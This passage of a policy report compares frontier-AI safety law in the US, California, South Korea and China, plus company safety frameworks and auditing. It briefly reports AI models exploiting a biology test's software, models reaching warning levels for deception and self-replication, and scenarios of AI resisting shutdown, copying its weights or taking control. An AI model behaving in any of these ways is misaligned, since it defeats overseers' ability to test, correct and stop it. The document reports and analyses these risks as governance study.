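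The first serious attempt at a federal statute was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4. Bullock finds that it takes some transparency provisions "almost verbatim" from SB 53. But it would also let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks and model cards, a power no state law clearly grants. Licensed outside auditors would assess whether a company keeps its promises and whether its precautions are adequate. The draft is less clear about what happens when an auditor finds them inadequate.

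In exchange, the draft would preempt, or override, state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. Its definition of development includes deciding before release whether a model satisfies "applicable safety or capability thresholds". Capability thresholds, which companies first used to limit themselves, would thus help define what states may not regulate.

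Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does rather than how it is labeled. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which federal law already covered. On that reading, the clause would also override California's training-data law and a Texas ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework so far but would still reject it as written. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the freeze.

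### The bills pending at the end of 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and requires frameworks, model cards, audits and incident reports. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". No state law copied from California includes such a power. The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would leave general laws and child protections in place.

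On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The same day, two Democrats and a Republican outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would include safety frameworks, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency powers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling it "a floor – not a ceiling".

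By then Anthropic had given Congress its own bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it uses language from California's laws and would override some state laws on the same subjects. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the same thresholds to define which risks a company has to write about. Anthropic's draft also uses them to limit when the government can intervene, a much more consequential use than California's legislators gave them in a disclosure law.

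Even the most restrictive proposal uses a computing threshold. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause training above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the department's head would adjust the threshold every year, which avoids one of SB 53's weaknesses.

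None of these bills had passed by early December, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress begins in January. At the December panel, neither the Utah bill's Republican author nor the head of a privacy group expected a comprehensive law within a year.

### State clauses that accept federal rules

California and New York had already prepared for a federal law while keeping their own. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal reporting scheme that is at least as strict as the state's. New York's new office can designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents as a way to meet certain reporting duties, and a developer that uses this option must notify the office.

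If Congress required companies to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and both states designated that law, a developer could satisfy their incident rules with the federal report. It would still have to publish a framework and transparency reports under each state's law, because the clauses don't cover them. The June order would probably not qualify, since it offers the government access to models but does not set up incident reporting.

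Such a clause saves companies duplicate paperwork and lets the state refuse a weak federal scheme. The original FRONTIER Act would override state duties in the covered areas even if the federal ones were less strict. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws. Somebody would then have to decide whether, for example, New York's 72-hour deadline with a narrow definition of an incident protects people better than a longer federal deadline with a broad one.

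## South Korea and China

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, nine months before California enacted SB 53. The Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, sets safety duties for AI systems above a computing threshold. Most of it promotes the AI industry or regulates particular uses, such as hiring and medical devices. In the amended version (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), one article out of more than 40 deals with the safety of the most powerful systems. China has no comparable statute. Chinese officials and researchers have written about the dangers of such systems in non-binding guidance, while the country's binding rules mostly control the content that AI services provide to the public.

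### Korea's duties for the largest systems

Article 32, as translated in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), requires a company to identify, assess and reduce the risks of a covered system throughout its life, to have a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and to send the ministry the results. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, critiques the Act but also belongs to the presidential AI council, which has told the ministry to amend other parts of it.

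The government's enforcement decree decides which systems Article 32 covers. A system must meet three conditions:

1. Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
2. It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
3. Its risks could have broad and significant effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The ministry spells out the duties in a guideline, which is not legally binding. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes its contents. (Eichen gives the threshold in operations "per second", but the Act counts the cumulative total.) The developer looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security flaws and possible misuse, drawing on research, past incidents and red-team tests, in which people try to make the system misbehave. It updates the assessment every quarter. The assessors may work for the same company, but they must be independent of the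 teams that develop, sell and market the system. After adding safeguards, the developer assesses the risk again to check that they worked.

Suppose an American company concludes on March 1 that its new model meets all three conditions. It has three months to send the ministry its documents. If it discovers a new risk in August, it must submit an update within a month. If the model causes a serious safety incident, the company must tell the ministry within 24 hours of learning about it, send a first report on its response within seven days and report on the resolution within 15 days.

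The 24-hour deadline is shorter than California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours, and the guideline defines an incident more broadly. Harmful or illegal outputs, leaks of personal information and loss of control can all count if the effect on life, safety or fundamental rights is significant. California and New York count loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looks more like an incident under the Korean definition than under either American one. The Act probably does not cover a test inside an American company, though, because it applies to foreign firms only when their systems may affect users in Korea.

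Korea also covers a case that SB 53 seems to miss, in which one company trains a model to just below the threshold and another pushes it over with further training. According to Eichen, a company that substantially modifies a system can take on the developer's duties, for example by fine-tuning it in a way that changes its risks or by making changes that affect at least a third of its parameters. The second company would probably have to comply if the finished system met the other two conditions.

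The public gets much less information than in California because Article 32 requires companies to report to the ministry but not to publish anything. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year. During that period it will investigate only serious cases, such as loss of life or human rights abuses. The ministry's power to issue corrective and suspension orders matters more to a large company than the fine, and California's regulators have no similar power under SB 53.

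### Which models qualify

According to Park, no Korean model reaches 10^26 operations, and probably only a few American ones do. He cites Epoch AI's projections of 3.8 x 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 x 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, but calls them speculative. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, may already fail the second condition because it is no longer state of the art. A covered model can therefore drop out of the category, which cannot happen in California. GPT-6 Astra very likely qualifies, assuming that OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train it.

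The strictest safety duties in Korean law apply, for now, only to foreign companies. A foreign company must appoint a representative in Korea if it meets any of several thresholds, such as annual revenue of 1 trillion won or an average of one million daily users there.

The second and third conditions leave room for argument, though the draft decree would have left more. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* shows that the draft combined the 10^26 figure with criteria that the ministry would announce separately. The final decree states the criteria itself, so officials would have to amend the decree to change them. A company would still be the first to assess its own model, and it could claim that the model's risks are too small to count.

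Civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would hurt Korea's competitiveness, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls computing thresholds a blunt instrument and prefers oversight of performance to reporting on process. Overseeing performance would suit a hiring tool, whose errors an inspector can count, but it is less practical for a catastrophe that has not happened. Park objects that the threshold counts only the computation used in training, although newer models gain much of their ability from computation used while answering.

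### Where Korea's text came from

Park writes that Article 32 follows the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and takes "partial inspiration" from SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed. The timing is consistent with this, since a parliamentary committee merged 19 AI bills into one on November 26, 2024, six months after the Seoul summit and two months after the veto. But Park cites the declarations and the bill, not a record of how officials drafted the article. His account has some credibility because the ministry had sought his advice on AI law since 2021, though he had advised against copying the EU.

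The conditions in the decree seem to have different sources. Parliament left the threshold to the government, which chose the American figure of 10^26 even though the main model for the Act was the EU's law, which uses 10^25. The third condition probably came from the Act. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), CSET's translation of the opening articles, defines "high-impact AI" as systems that could significantly affect "human life, safety, or fundamental rights", almost the same words as in the decree.

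In late 2024, Korean legislators replaced "high-risk" with "high-impact", a term Park traces to a Canadian bill that expired the following January. An analysis from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, also finds articles in the Korean Act that resemble Canadian and European ones, but resemblance alone doesn't show which text the drafters used. The ministry named three sources for the separate duties on high-impact AI, none of them an AI company's document: a guideline from Korea's telecommunications standards body, the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, and the EU's AI Act.

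Korea is therefore a useful test of the idea that lawmakers borrow from companies because they lack expertise. Expertise was scarce on the responsible parliamentary committee, where eleven of the 20 members were former journalists and three had a background in science or technology. The ministry wanted a law quickly, and the chairman of another committee said parliament should pass the bill first and fix it later. Yet the legislators seem to have borrowed mostly from other governments, and company ideas reached them indirectly.

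Korea did not adopt all of the companies' safety ideas. It co-hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments, but Article 32 does not require companies to set thresholds or to commit, as their own frameworks do, to holding back a model. The guideline's risk assessment weighs a risk's severity, likelihood, frequency and manageability, as risk management does in many industries. The guideline also covers bias and privacy, which most frontier frameworks leave out.

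### Naver's framework

Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine, has the best-known safety framework of any Korean company but falls outside Article 32. It published its AI Safety Framework in June 2024, a month after signing the Seoul commitments. The framework covers loss of human control and misuse. For loss of control, Naver aims to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance grows sixfold. For misuse, it assesses each system's purpose and need for safeguards, and in some cases would open the system only to authorized users.

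Google DeepMind's framework had used the same two figures, three months and sixfold, a month earlier. Three months is an obvious interval, but two companies are unlikely to have chosen sixfold independently, so Naver probably took that figure from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind applied it to computation, whereas Naver's rule applies it to performance and uses computation only as an indicator.

Article 32 doesn't reach Samsung's on-device AI either, so for both companies the Seoul commitments remain voluntary in practice.

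The government has not made frontier safety a priority in its revisions since January. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a draft amendment to the decree, with changes due on July 21, 2026. The amendment adds jobseekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region to the groups whose access to AI the government must consider, and helps public bodies identify AI products to favour when they buy. The presidential council's list of problems to fix, which Park helped draw up, mainly concerns who must protect whom under the rules for high-impact AI.

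### What binds Chinese companies

China regulates AI by application. Park lists four sets of binding rules, covering recommendation algorithms (2022), deepfakes and similar "deep synthesis" (2023), generative AI services (2023) and labels on AI-generated content (2025). None contains a computing threshold. A company that runs a recommendation service that can shape public opinion must file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The 2023 rules on generative AI require both this filing and a security assessment for public services that can shape public opinion. The same rules require content to uphold "core socialist values".

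Those 2023 rules exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a highly dangerous model and use it internally without the rules applying. Internal use is one of the few areas where California's law is clearly ahead.

China does set numerical pass marks, but they apply to content. In 2024 the standards committee TC260 specified that a generative AI service should refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. China turned these requirements into a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that wants approval for a public chatbot has good reason to meet it.

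The pass mark on xAI's biology and chemistry test is nearly the same as the Chinese test's, almost certainly by coincidence. Five percent is a conventional cutoff, and the Chinese test is largely about politics and social order.

### TC260's two frameworks

TC260, part of China's national standards administration, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on September 9, 2024, to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, such as flawed models and data, and those that arise from its use. It is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

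One passage in version 1.0 closely resembles President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Both describe serious risks to national security, the economy and public health. Both give the example of AI that makes it easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire and use weapons of mass destruction, to which TC260 added missiles. Both then cite cyberattacks on a wide range of targets through the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws. The framework does not credit the order, but the examples come in the same sequence with much the same verbs, so its drafters very probably worked from the American text. The order in turn resembles the 2023 paper on frontier regulation that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind co-wrote. An idea from that paper seems to have reached a Chinese standards committee through the order in about 14 months.

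Version 1.0 also warned that AI might one day acquire resources, replicate itself and try to take control from humans. China had already signed the Bletchley Declaration, which lists control problems among the risks of frontier AI, so its officials did not need a company's framework to learn about this risk.

TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it a significant evolution. The new version gives more attention to weapons, open-source models and the labour market, and adds a rubric for grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project in China, highlights the detailed technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life.

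Loss of control went from being one listed risk to a governing principle of the framework. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, in a commentary on the regulator's website, called this a "major leap" in the thinking behind the framework. He wrote that the framework should protect the long-term survival of humanity as well as national security and social stability. State media had an interest in presenting the change as large, and version 1.0 already included the risk, but such language on an official website suggests that Chinese officials no longer treat loss of control as a foreign concern.

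Another expert told China Daily that version 2.0 brought China closer to international norms, citing "trustworthy AI" and "AI for good", phrases that come from international organizations rather than frontier companies. According to the English version in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator's statement also lists the inclusive sharing of technology worldwide as an aim. Version 2.0 added new dangers but kept political content on its list of risks, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that the Communist Party's concern with "information content risks" remained as strong as before.

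### Company promises and coloured lines

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close government ties. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and can't do, and support research on frontier safety. These promises overlap with the ones companies made in Seoul, which DeepSeek never signed. Unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese one sets no thresholds and contains no promise to withhold a model. It is closer to the promises American companies made to the White House in 2023 than to Anthropic's framework.

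In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which introduced thresholds. A red line marks intolerable risk, and a yellow line gives early warning. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where developers can release it with routine monitoring. Between the lines, they must strengthen safeguards and control who has access. Above the red line, they must suspend development, deployment or both.

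The assessors place a model in a zone by considering the setting in which people will use it, the source of the threat and the abilities that would make the harm possible. This is broader than a capability threshold. A model with dangerous biological knowledge might be in different zones depending on whether anyone can download it or only a few vetted scientists can use it. But assessors have more to judge, and a developer could avoid the red zone by promising a safer setting.

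Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the scheme to recent models the same month and found none above a red line. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or autonomous AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most were also there for biological and chemical risks. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. The results are more than a year old, so they reveal little about the models of late 2026, but they show that Chinese researchers were running the same kinds of dangerous-capability tests as Western laboratories. The tests also covered persuasion, which OpenAI had recently stopped tracking.

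| | Korea's Act, decree and guideline | China's binding AI rules | TC260's version 2.0 | Shanghai–Concordia framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | 10^26 operations and two further conditions | Mainly a service for the public | Nothing; guidance for all AI | A developer's choice to adopt it |
| Loss of control | An incident to report | Not a separate subject | A governing principle | Tested through deception, self-replication and autonomous research |
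| Limits on risk | None set | Pass marks for refusing questions | Grades of risk | Yellow and red lines |
| Political content | Not a separate subject | Central | Central | Not a separate subject |
| Who wrote it | Parliament and ministry | Government agencies | State standards committee | State-backed laboratory and a private organization |

The similarity between the red line and a Western capability threshold is probably more than coincidence, because there is a record of contact. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which discusses capability thresholds and company frameworks, lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI among its writers. China and South Korea both nominated members of its advisory panel, and Naver and LG AI Research reviewed drafts alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The report appeared after the Shanghai framework, so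 it cannot have been the source, but it shows that the same people were in conversation. The industry reviewers did not have to agree with the text.

None of this yet imposes duties on Chinese developers like those in SB 53 or the EU's Act. Scholars proposed a general AI law in 2024, but Park considers its adoption unlikely. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, contains an article on AI that directs the state to improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring and assessment. It sets no computing threshold and doesn't require companies to write safety frameworks.

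## Company frameworks rewritten after the laws were passed

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework but lets it revise that framework at any time, so the developer can change much of what the law requires of it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the developer has 30 days after a material modification to publish the new version with a justification. No regulator approves the change or assesses the justification, and the statute doesn't define "material". In Korea, by contrast, the ministry has to amend a decree to change its safety rules.

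Suppose a company's framework requires outside testing before it releases any model above a biological threshold. On June 1 the company concludes that its new model is above the threshold, and the outside testers say they need until August. The company deletes the requirement on June 2, releases the model on June 10 and publishes the revised framework on July 2, explaining that its internal tests are now good enough. It has apparently followed the framework in force on each of those days. Its transparency report must disclose the extent of third-party involvement, so readers would learn on June 10 that nobody outside had tested the model, but not that the company's framework had required outside testing nine days earlier.

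The Attorney General could reply that the law holds a developer to its published framework, so the old version bound the company until July 2. That seems the better reading, but a company could avoid the argument by publishing the change before the release. It could also redact parts of the new text, because the redaction clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* covers any document a developer publishes under the section, presumably including the justification for the change.

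Companies can have good reasons to revise their frameworks. Anthropic's first framework left its fourth safety level undefined, and OpenAI had to retire a biology test after its models learned to exploit the test software. A law that prohibited changes to the 2023 frameworks would have preserved their mistakes. But SB 53 treats repairing a bad test the same way as dropping an inconvenient promise.

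### Three revisions

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, so the law can't have caused the change. Under the new version, OpenAI may lower its requirements for a kind of danger if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

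OpenAI's reasoning is based on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, strict limits on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. But the least careful developer then determines how far the others may relax their limits, and that developer may not be subject to any of these laws. Anthropic had avoided this problem in 2023 by leaving rivals' models out of its baseline for measuring risk.

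If a company used the clause in a framework enforceable under SB 53, it would be following the framework rather than modifying it, so the 30-day rule would not apply. The public would depend on the company's promise to announce the adjustment.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, about eight weeks after SB 53 did. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause when safeguards fell short, except in extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. Under the new policy, it no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over competitors. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

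Anthropic's main reason was that a company that stops alone may leave the frontier to less careful developers. It had hoped its example would lead to rules for everyone, but it thought American policy had turned towards competitiveness instead. It had also found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company probably couldn't achieve some of the security it wanted at the highest levels without government help.

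Anthropic could have given the first reason in 2023, when it made the promise, so the failure of its hopes for regulation probably matters more. Its later conduct partly supports its account. In April it withheld its Mythos model from general release, though it had not promised to. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a June essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules modelled on aviation. Qualified third parties would test every model above a computing threshold, and companies could not release models that failed to meet high safety standards. Supporting such rules is consistent with refusing to stop alone, because they would apply to every company. However, Anthropic's own draft bill later in the year was narrower, since it would have required the government to convince a federal judge before blocking a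 model.

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as meeting the "baseline legal requirements" of several frontier AI laws. The document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the separate Safety and Security Framework that the EU's Code requires. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

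A practical reason to write a separate legal document is that officials can check it more easily if it uses the definitions in both California's law and the EU's Code than they can check a company policy that uses neither. California's law covers catastrophic risk from single incidents, while the Code covers systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had stopped tracking under the Preparedness Framework.

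### Which document the law enforces

Anthropic had already separated the two kinds of document in December 2025, when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework for California. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of losing control of a model. It also covers how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy, even where it differed from the law or went further.

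| Document | Published or rewritten | Role in California | Does the 30-day rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Company policy | Apparently not since May 2026 |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Legal framework | Yes |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | February 2026 | Company policy | Apparently not |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Legal framework | Yes |

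Anthropic therefore dropped its best-known promise from a document it did not treat as its legal framework. SB 53 apparently did not require Anthropic to publish the new version or its reasons, but the company published both.

The Attorney General could challenge the separation. The statute defines a framework as documented "technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both companies' voluntary policies fit that description. But the law requires "a" framework, which suggests that a company may choose one document to meet the requirement. The ban on misleading statements probably applies to the voluntary policies too, because it covers what a developer tells the public, in any document, about its management of catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to follow a voluntary policy while ignoring it could still break the law.

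Companies can keep promises that go beyond the legal minimum in a separate voluntary policy, which partly undoes what California's legislature intended when it made frameworks compulsory. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, concerned a sentence in the Preparedness Framework. Anyone making a similar complaint now would first have to show that the Frontier Governance Framework contains the same promise.

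It might be worse, though, if the law covered every safety document a company published. Coglianese and Lazer's model implies that a firm has a reason to promise less when it expects the state to enforce its plan, so the company's lawyers might cut the ambitious parts from all of the documents. With two documents, those parts at least stay public, where journalists and employees can hold the company to them.

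### When banks measured their own risk

A similar argument arose in bank regulation over whether firms should write their own standard. A bank must fund part of its lending with its own capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. The international minimum is 8 percent of the bank's assets, weighted for risk. Basel II, a 2004 accord among supervisors from the major economies, let banks calculate those weights with their own models, starting from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default.

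Suppose a bank lends $100 billion to companies. At a standard risk weight of 100 percent, it needs $8 billion in capital. If its model produces an average weight of 40 percent, it needs only $3.2 billion and can use the difference to lend more. A bank therefore has a reason to prefer a model that gives its loans low risk weights.

In 2013 the Basel Committee, which had written the accord, compared the results of 32 large banks, partly by having them assess the same borrowers. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. Differences in modelling could move a capital ratio of 10 percent up or down by as much as two percentage points, although most banks were much closer together. Up to three quarters of the variation in the banks' overall risk weights came from real differences in their assets.

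The Committee responded in December 2017 by setting a floor. A bank may still use its models, but its total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5 percent of what the standard formula gives. If the bank in the example held only those loans, its capital requirement would rise from $3.2 billion to $5.8 billion. The Committee also stopped banks from using their own models for some assets, such as shares.

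AI companies have much the same incentive, since they gain from a framework under which their models count as safe enough to release. In one respect California was more trusting than the bank supervisors, because a bank needed its supervisor's approval before using its own model.

The analogy with banking is weaker for the remedy. Borrowers default every year, so supervisors can check a bank's estimates against what happened, but no AI model has caused a catastrophe that could test a company's estimate. The floor is also set at 72.5 percent of the result of a standard formula, and there is no equivalent formula for the risk of a biological attack. A regulator could still copy the Committee's comparison by giving several companies' testers the same model and seeing whether they reached the same verdict. Since most of the variation among banks reflected real differences in risk, differences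 between AI companies' frameworks don't prove that anyone is cheating.

### Standards that companies could not rewrite

On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations for minimum safety rules. He had ordered the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in September, after the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The state's Government Operations Agency produced it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. It is 85 pages long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Its central proposal is that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Independent organizations would test and verify companies' work throughout training, development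 and deployment.

A company could still write and revise its own framework, but the framework could not fall below the state's standard. For example, the clause on competitors in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would let OpenAI loosen its safeguards only as far as that standard allowed. Which document a company called its legal framework would also matter less, because the most important duties would no longer come from the company's own text.

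The licensed evaluators would turn the standards into test procedures and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Companies would also have to prove their compliance, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode that argues for the plan. If they couldn't, a court could bar further development until they did. That would be close to the pause Anthropic stopped promising, with a judge deciding when it applied.

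The emergency shutdown power would let officials order a company to halt a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Companies would need a tested shutdown plan that covers cases where the model resists or copies its weights elsewhere.

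Other recommendations would restore or extend what legislators cut from SB 53 in 2025. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that whistleblower protection would cover contractors and former employees, and that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Companies would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, and disclose each quarter how much computing power they devote to AI systems that do AI research. The state could cap that share.

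California had begun building a supply of auditors before the report. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which provides for a more qualified group called independent verification organizations. Under SB 813 as it stood in June 2026, a seven-member commission, with two seats for businesses that develop or use AI, would write two kinds of standards for these organizations. A minimum compliance standard would cover whether a system met state law. An advanced safety standard would also cover whether the remaining risk was appropriate, given the system's uses and the harm it could do.

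As with the Illinois audits, a company with a weak capability threshold could pass the first kind of check, because only the second would examine the threshold itself. But in the June text, failing a standard did not by itself make a company liable, and neither law requires an audit. The November recommendations would make the standards binding and the verification compulsory.

They leave open the hard question of who selects and pays the auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to get more work. The report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators itself, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, in a reaction collected in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), notes that it leaves the selection and payment of auditors for the legislature to decide. If companies still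 selected and paid them, the companies would have a say in who interprets the standards the state had taken over.

The governor's office published a selection of reactions, nearly all favourable. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to put standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers into law, and said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Wiblin points out that Becerra didn't mention the cap on automated AI research.

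The plan covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or harm to children, although it argues that a system of licensed auditors would make those harms easier to assess later. A minimum standard written by state officials would therefore leave out many of the same subjects as the companies' frameworks. The plan is probably this narrow because Newsom commissioned it in response to runaway AI agents and because SB 53 had already defined the field in terms of catastrophic risk.

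The recommendations bind no one until the legislature acts. Companies could challenge a new law for violating free speech, regulating beyond California's borders or, in the case of shutdown orders, denying due process. There are also too few qualified evaluators to audit every large developer in depth. A law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. With a two-thirds vote in both houses, legislators could make it effective immediately. They could also pass it by simple majority in a special session, and it would take effect about three months after the session ends.

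## The researchers and think tanks between companies and legislators

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, was one of four outside experts who advised on California's November 2026 recommendations. She had co-written the July 2023 paper that defined frontier models. According to Random Lengths News, the others were Jason Goldman, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. All three had worked in or advised the federal government, and Goldman had also been an early product leader at Google and Twitter.

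Like Hadfield, many of the people who carried the companies' safety concepts into law worked at universities, research institutes and advocacy groups. Some wrote papers with company employees, and others drafted official texts or sponsored bills.

### People who worked on several texts

| Person | One text | Another text |
|---|---|---|
| Markus Anderljung | Lead author of the July 2023 paper | Helped write the EU Code's safety chapter |
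| Gillian Hadfield | Co-author of the July 2023 paper | Advised on California's 2026 recommendations |
| Yoshua Bengio | Led the International AI Safety Report | Chaired a working group for the EU Code |
| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair for the EU Code's transparency chapter | Lead author of the 2025 California report |
| Scott Singer | Co-author of the 2025 California report | Lead writer of Carnegie's 2026 report on SB 53 |

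CSIS cites Bengio and Bommasani as its examples of people who linked separate processes. Bengio, a computer scientist, publicly supported SB 1047 and began work on the EU Code shortly after Newsom vetoed the bill. CSIS adds that many civil society organizations worked on both the EU Code and American state bills, and that state lawmakers coordinated with one another. It found no voices from the Global South in this process.

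Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research institute, when he led the 2023 paper. Later that year he was lead author of a paper on how outsiders could scrutinize frontier models. Two GovAI researchers then helped write the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, which GovAI republished. A GovAI researcher also helped write the EU Code, and the institute has issued a brief on what the Code requires companies to disclose about a model's intended behaviour.

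### How thresholds and audits reached SB 53

The capability threshold has the best-documented route into California law. The idea went from METR's founders to Anthropic and then to other companies. In June 2025, the California working group wrote that many companies had published frameworks with thresholds that "will trigger concrete, safety-focused actions", as quoted in Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. A month later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding capability thresholds to SB 53, citing the working group's report as its source.

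The committee took annual audits from the same report, but the final law kept only the thresholds, which the leading companies already used. The researchers had presented both ideas to the legislature, so their choice of ideas can't explain why only one became law. In February 2026, Senator Wiener predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast.

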